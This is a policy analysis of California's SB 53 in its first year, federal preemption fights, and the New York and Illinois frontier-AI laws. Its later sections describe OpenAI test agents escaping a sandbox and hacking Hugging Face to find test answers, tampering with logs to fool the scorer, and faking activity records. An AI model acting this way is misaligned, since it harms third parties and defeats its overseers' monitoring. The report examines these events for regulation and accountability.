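- **The SECURE Data Act.** Bonta led 18 attorneys general and state agencies in opposing this privacy bill on 2 June. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (2026) objected that it would replace California's privacy law with weaker protections.

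On 4 November, Attorney General Bonta repeated his support for the Senate bill to protect children online, this time as part of a coalition of 45 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online*, 2026).

When he signed SB 53, Newsom had been more open to a single national rule, provided it was at least as protective as California's. Under Bonta's approach, California could add its own requirements even if the federal law were strong, so developers might still face two sets of rules.

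Wiener's position was close to Bonta's. Speaking in Washington on 9 February 2026, he said it was "absurd" for Congress to pass no AI rules while forbidding states to pass any. He pointed out that the moratorium proposed in 2025 was broad enough to block state laws against pornographic deepfakes. He said SB 53 would make a good national standard, but not necessarily the only one, as Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reported.

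He also predicted that the outside audits dropped from SB 53 might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would prevent the state from requiring them.

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Lawmakers in the states with the leading AI laws criticized the framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

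Bauer-Kahan accused Washington of abandoning its responsibility to protect Americans from AI (Axios, *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration was happy to work on legislation consistent with its framework.

Newsom's statements grew more combative later in the year. A federal order directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and on 30 September he signed Executive Order N-10-26, which keeps the name "Artificial Intelligence" in California. His office described the order as "declaring the obvious" in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). When he proposed mandatory safety rules on 18 November, he said California was showing the country "what responsible leadership looks like", according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI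 rules as US template* (2026).

He also had a political reason to draw the contrast. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) described him as a presumptive presidential candidate. Wiener won a seat in the U.S. House of Representatives, and on 3 December 2026 he was urging the new Congress to take "very strong action" on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

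### Californians who favored a single federal rule

Some of the strongest support for the order came from Silicon Valley. Sacks, a venture capitalist there, said at the signing that state bills had produced a "confusing patchwork" and called for one federal standard. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the Menlo Park venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the order let companies focus on innovation while Congress finished the job. He argued that America's position in the global AI race depended on Congress acting.

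SB 53 does not require developers to get state approval before training or releasing a model, so Trump's complaint that companies could not build if they needed permission from 50 states does not apply to it. The cost of preparing different reports for different states is a more relevant concern.

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Stockton Democrat who criticized the order, said he understood why separate state rules would burden companies. He compared the problem to state emissions and privacy laws and expected legislators to keep proposing narrow AI bills. His own plan was a set of voluntary standards on subjects such as watermarking and the accuracy of medical evaluations.

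In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

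The proposal partly addressed Wiener's complaint by offering federal duties in exchange for preemption. It still did not meet Bonta's test, because California could not enforce stricter rules on model development during those three years.

### Executive Order N-5-26

Newsom's first formal act after the federal framework was Executive Order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, which covers the state's own purchases and use of AI. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, his office presented the order mainly as a reply to federal contracting decisions.

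The order gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until 28 July 2026, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against misuse of its technology. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* lists three subjects, though the departments could recommend others:

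- exploiting or distributing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- using models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it;
- violating civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting rights, human autonomy, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

Under the certifications, as under SB 53, companies describe their safeguards without having to meet a set technical standard. But the certifications' three subjects concern everyday harms and civil liberties, not catastrophic risk. The order also did not make any certification mandatory. It called for recommendations that the state "may" build into its contracting process where existing procurement law allows, and set no deadline for the state to do so.

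The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) separately had to recommend, by the same date, any changes needed to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. These changes could have harsher consequences for vendors, including suspension or ineligibility for state contracts.

The rest of the order deals with the government's own work. It calls for wider staff access to vetted AI tools, more training, a pilot website that organizes public services around events such as starting a business, and guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video.

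Another clause lets California judge for itself any company that the federal government designates a supply-chain risk. The state's chief information security officer must review any new designation. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. The officer may also review other federal procurement changes and recommend a response.

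Axios called this "a clear shot" at the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026. Newsom's order does not name Anthropic. It covers only "new" designations, so it is unclear whether the security officer must review one that the Pentagon made before 30 March.

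OpenAI welcomed the order, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment. Several policy experts told Axios that the order might not have much legal force but would still influence companies, because they all want California's business.

### Why a state has more freedom as a buyer

SB 53 binds every developer within its scope, while a purchasing condition binds only companies that choose to sell to the state. Courts give states more freedom to set purchasing conditions because a state, like any private customer, can decide what to buy and from whom.

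The difference weakens the interstate commerce argument that the December 2025 order directs the Justice Department to use. Under the "market participant" doctrine, the constitutional limit on state interference with interstate commerce does not apply when a state itself buys or sells goods. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage.

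Preemption is also harder to establish when a state manages its own purchases. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require its contractors to accept a labor agreement. Federal labor law would have barred the state from imposing such an agreement on private projects, but here the agency was acting as the customer.

A state loses this protection if it uses its purchases to regulate conduct that has little to do with what it is buying. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down the policy because Wisconsin was in effect adding its own punishment to federal penalties.

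The certifications are easiest to defend if they concern the AI tools that California will use. The proposal to exclude companies over court findings is harder to defend, since it resembles Wisconsin's policy and could cover conduct unrelated to any state contract. A challenger could also quote the order's introduction, which calls public procurement a powerful tool "to shape market behavior". But the challenger would still have to identify a federal law that the exclusion obstructs. Wisconsin lost because Congress had created a detailed system for enforcing labor law, and Congress has not created a comparable system for AI.

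The supply-chain clause is legally sound when California spends its own money. But when a purchase uses a federal grant, the state must follow the grant's conditions, whatever its security officer concludes.

The December order partly reflects this distinction, since its limited exemptions include state procurement. California has more freedom as a buyer, but its contract terms bind only developers that sell to the state, whereas SB 53 also covers those that don't.

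## SB 53's first year in force

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. She was speaking at a hearing on 10 August 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Which companies had to comply

Compliance is hard to judge partly because it is unclear which companies the law covers. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, and in January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI as clearly qualifying. Coverage depends on a company's revenue, which is often public, and on the computing power used to train its models, which few developers disclose. California also has no register of the developers it considers covered. If a big AI company has no framework on its website, an outsider cannot tell whether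 it is breaking the law or is not covered.

The presence of a framework isn't enough to show that SB 53 had an effect either, because leading developers had frameworks before any law required them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's web page for reports under SB 53, describes publishing a framework as an industry practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The page gives inconsistent and insufficient reporting by some developers as the reason for the mandate. For a company that already had a framework, the main change in January was that breaking it became a violation of state law.

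The Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, treats coverage as one of California's basic early choices. The state's emergency office cannot make that choice alone, because only the legislature can change the statute's definitions.

### How firm the companies' promises were

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that four of the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if it approached certain red lines. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the companies had meanwhile suggested in public that they were open to pausing.

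SB 53 lets a company weaken its commitments as long as it publishes and justifies the change, which makes the change easier to notice. The Attorney General can then enforce only the commitments that remain.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, noted that neither state explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply. Two companies could both address "thresholds" and "assessments", as SB 53 requires, while one runs months of experiments and the other does a brief internal review.

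A dispute over one sentence in OpenAI's framework showed early in the year how much can depend on a framework's exact wording.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk thresholds and safeguards.

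According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone on long tasks. The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring them for strong hacking ability alone.

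The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He pointed out that a company may choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

The relevant provision of SB 53, Section 22757.12(a), requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not this duty, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a complete defense. OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the framework never required the safeguards in this case, and a court would have to decide what the disputed sentence meant.

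In the safety report, OpenAI presented its statement as an explanation of what the framework had always meant. If a court instead considered it a material change, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and justify the revision. Without that requirement, a company could make a broad promise in its framework and narrow it in the technical report for each new model.

The Attorney General's Office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Fortune described an investigation of the complaint only as a possibility. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation of OpenAI over a separate matter, its AI agents' intrusion during the summer into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools.

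As far as is publicly known, California has not sought a penalty from any company under SB 53, though that does not show that every company complied. Groups such as the Midas Project can gather evidence and complain, but only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case. No court has yet interpreted a company's framework.

### The reporting channel at Cal OES

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through a secure online portal, which accepts incident reports and large developers' summaries of internal-use risk.

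The law's default schedule is one summary every three months, so a large developer that assessed the risks of using its models internally should have filed three by the start of October. These summaries could be the most valuable evidence SB 53 produces, since they cover models that the public has not seen. They are also the least likely to become public, because the annual report that Cal OES must write covers critical safety incidents, not internal-use summaries.

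Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) explained that incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that even the copies legislators and the governor receive may omit material that companies call trade secrets. Rishi Bommasani, who led the writing of the working group report behind SB 53, hoped that a separate California law on training data would make AI companies more open.

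Cal OES's page for the law gives no count of the reports the agency has received. Comments at the August hearing suggest the number may be small. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, testified that even the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

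Cal OES's first anonymized summary of incidents is due in 2027, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted. According to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The Attorney General must also report to the legislature on the warnings whistleblowers submitted.

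Keeping developers anonymous will be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If the summary describes a single incident in any detail, readers may be able to guess which developer was involved. Cal OES could avoid this by giving only totals, but legislators would learn little from them about what went wrong or which rule might have prevented it.

Ziosi and her co-authors also consider how the state should triage incident reports, deciding which need attention first. Triage requires technical judgment, and Michael Chen, a co-author of the report, has since joined Cal OES. The office can triage only the information it receives, and the Carnegie report separately urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

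*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticized the state laws for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. For example, if a developer reported that a model had deceived its monitors, an investigator would need records of the model's actions and of the monitoring system at the time to check the account. If the developer had already deleted those records, the investigator could not check it, even if the report was timely.

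### Useful evidence or self-assessment

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn. Ziosi and her co-authors call it a "critical first step" that lets companies design their own safety practices while producing evidence for later rules. They argue that California's experience could also inform federal policy. Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

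The Midas Project's complaint gives this view some support. The group could compare OpenAI's framework with the company's safety report because both were public. Under SB 53, the apparent mismatch could have legal consequences, whereas without the law the group could only have argued that OpenAI broke a voluntary promise.

Evidence of dangerous AI behavior is a weaker argument for the law. The Carnegie report says that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, and it cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. But the best-known case became public through Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and disclosed it, rather than through a report under SB 53. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own testing.

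Companies that volunteer such information may also look worse than those that stay silent. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, according to KQED. Models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others may also have escaped without the companies disclosing it. Meta later publicized an incident of its own. A reporting law should remove this advantage of staying silent, but only for events that developers must report.

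Critics object more generally that companies still assess themselves. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a 2026 survey posted on the forum LessWrong, Felix Moses complained that developers write most of the disclosures themselves. He argued that these documents consistently understate threats and leave out important information, and he wanted more independent evaluators. He did not systematically compare company reports with outside findings, so his post is better evidence of what advocates want than of how often companies err.

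The way the Hugging Face investigation was conducted is stronger evidence for the same objection. Outside researchers examined the incident because OpenAI allowed them to, and they accepted limits on the period and the questions they could study. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that work on setting up mandatory audits could have started under SB 1047, which was vetoed.

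OpenAI itself asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Carnegie paper likewise argues that California should go beyond SB 53 in governing advanced AI, by strengthening its system of evaluation and assessment and by preparing for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance much faster.

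Two people involved in the Carnegie report have since joined companies that the law is meant to oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and states that they finished their work on it beforehand. The moves don't discredit the analysis, but they show that California's regulators, outside experts and AI companies all recruit from the same small pool of people.

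SB 53's first year has supported its critics on independent checking. The public can read what companies promise, but the state has released little evidence about whether they keep those promises. It will be easier to judge how useful SB 53 is as a source of evidence once Cal OES publishes its first summary.

### The laws in New York and Illinois

Two other large states followed California's model after President Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, eight days after the order, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, introduced in January and signed in March, closely aligned the law with SB 53. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

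Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. John Bailey's October report for AEI also groups them together as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The table draws on Gluck's comparison and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

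| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
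| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

SB 53 and New York's law have matching thresholds but differ somewhat in scope. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities. SB 53 has neither limit.

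New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot wait to report until an internal investigation is certain. Developers that operate in both states will probably have to meet New York's deadline, so California's 15-day limit will give them little extra time.

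According to Gluck, New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so its shorter deadline does not make more kinds of incident reportable. Developers need not report events outside that definition in either state.

New York also has a register of large frontier developers, which Californians could use as a rough guide to which companies should have frameworks under SB 53. Each developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The department will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current statement or gives false information in one. Developers also pay a proportionate share of the program's costs.

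California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's regulator can make rules and so could clarify some requirements without waiting for another bill. However, New York's law has no whistleblower protections, whereas SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities.

Illinois protects whistleblowers and lets covered employees use a hotline run by its attorney general. The hotline is a clearer difference from California's rules than the state's anonymous internal reporting channel, which gives employees monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine also presents that channel as going beyond California's rules, but SB 53 already requires one like it.

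The most important addition in Illinois is a yearly audit of each large frontier developer's compliance by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. No other American jurisdiction requires such audits of AI developers' safety practices.

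Illinois also allows a federal standard to substitute for some of the state's duties only if it requires third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. A federal rule that required only published frameworks and incident reports would not qualify.

OpenAI has endorsed the three-state approach as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly concluded that the laws would in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier AI safety, although companies must still deal with three agencies and different deadlines.

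Illinois's law may also bring some outside checking to California before California requires any. The three laws require frameworks to cover much the same topics, so a developer can use one document for all of them. If it does, the auditor it hires for Illinois will examine promises that California's Attorney General can enforce.

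## The OpenAI agent intrusion and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The intrusion has been the hardest test so far of SB 53's incident reporting rules.

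### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release drove most of the activity. Agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test, but the attack did not improve their scores.

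The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) gave these figures in a summary of an investigation by the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

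According to the state's lawsuit, the attack lasted about two and a half days, while the Washington Examiner gives six. The longer figure probably reflects the period the investigators studied, 7 to 13 July, which included the agents' preparations.

The disclosed harm was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face said they had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI said they had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), updated in late July, they also used four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, though the company said its customers'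 data was unaffected.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing.

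Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer must report any event that meets the full definition of one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agent intrusion did not meet three of the definitions because they require serious harm, and doubted that it met the fourth.

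Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents got deep into OpenAI's research systems, but even if they had reached model weights there, this category would not apply because nobody was hurt.

The intrusion meets only part of SB 53's standard for catastrophic harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. But access to five customer datasets falls far short of the required harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

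SB 53 counts a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so this category of incident does not apply either, even though it is the most natural description of what happened.

The intrusion is arguably reportable as deception, because that category requires no injury. It would qualify only if the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, the exclusion for evaluations does not cover the test, and the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

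When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found some evidence that they had. Greenblatt reported that agents tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, including by tampering with logs, and Mission Local wrote that they faked parts of their activity records. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer measures performance and is not one of its "controls or monitoring".

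SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers deception only when the evaluation was designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena thought the event arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that.

They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and an intrusion that causes little financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. The best evidence of increased risk comes from OpenAI, which in August called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. The state could cite that admission but would still have to connect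 the intrusion to harm on the scale SB 53 requires.

Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. Its testimony to the legislature on 10 August came 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. A spokesperson later defended the conclusion to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This reading of the law was reasonable on the evidence available in early August, but the log tampering makes it less certain. No court has ruled on the question.

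It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of the statement does not mention Cal OES. If the deception category applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The deadline would be later if the company learned of the log tampering only during the investigation that followed.

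Under a rule quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of the risk from using their models internally, and the state may have learned something from these. If OpenAI assessed that risk after the intrusion, it owed the state a summary, even if the intrusion was not a reportable incident. The clause that lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government, as published by Counsel Stack, does not mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticized limits on sharing this kind of information, because states often lack the expertise to act on national security risks themselves.

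The same gap exists in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those events. The law also did not cover a May incident, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

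Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He has a point, because that bill defined a safety incident as an event that increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the intrusion increased that risk enough to qualify.

Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They also wanted reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. To limit the burden, companies could report most such events periodically and file rapid reports only for the few that need an urgent response. They object that SB 53 requires a report only if an event involved deception or increased risk, when officials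 often need a report to find out whether it did.

A wider definition alone would not have given the state much information, because SB 53 requires reports to include little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena listed questions such a report would leave unanswered, including how secure the sandbox was, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI answered many of these in August, but voluntarily and in its own words. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommended giving regulators the power to decide what reports must contain and to investigate incidents.

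### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing its role, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team proposed two changes in a LinkedIn post, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
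- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around the company's internal controls.

The monitoring rule fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these evaluations. The company later calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

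However, the definition would not clearly cover agents that defaced a public website without touching confidential information. A duty to monitor also does not by itself require a company to tell the state what it finds, which was the gap the intrusion had exposed.

Both changes would make SB 53 more prescriptive. The law now requires large developers to describe their safeguards and follow those descriptions, but OpenAI's proposal would have the state require particular safeguards. A year earlier, the company had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of state rules.

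Some observers saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, said the new duties could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers, he said, would have to pay for monitoring technology, safety staff and internal committees, which would also slow them down. OpenAI itself had argued in its 2025 letter to Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but young companies often could not.

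OpenAI also had less to lose than its competitors because it had already begun requiring this kind of monitoring for its most capable models. The safeguards may be needed even if they give OpenAI a commercial advantage, and Kimura accepted that both explanations could be true. OpenAI said the new controls had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

The request came too late for the legislature to do much in 2026, because it could not pass ordinary bills after 31 August. OpenAI also endorsed four California AI bills and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

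### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

State attorneys general turned to laws not written for AI. In August, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, City & State PA (2026) reported.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He already had some leverage over the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with him that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report.

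California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to end a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

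On the first claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI told customers and the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it ignored its own policies and evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. For the nuisance claim, he cites the danger of the tests themselves. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed. He rejects descriptions of the event as a science fiction story about rogue machines.

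He also alleges that the problem is much larger than one intrusion. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the two figures count events in the same way, which they may not, the public knew of about a third of the cases. SB 53 would not have closed this gap, because it required OpenAI to report a loss of control to the state only if it killed or injured someone.

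Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money it improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations.

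OpenAI replied in a statement that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

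The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry, but they do not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. OpenAI did not explain the gap between 80 and 27 in its statement. The independent report cannot settle the matter either because, according to Mission Local, the investigators had agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded.

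### Why the state relied on general laws

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. But two of Bonta's main allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow its published framework. A violation of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers "unlawful" practices.

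SB 53 alone would have given the state a narrower basis for a claim. Its ban on misleading statements does not cover ordinary cybersecurity promises, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but not every internal rule. The Unfair Competition Law has none of these limits. Nuisance law is broader still because it lets the state challenge the testing itself without showing that OpenAI broke any promise.

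Fines under the general laws would not necessarily be larger than those under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could make the total far higher. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models is probably a more serious threat to the company than the fines.

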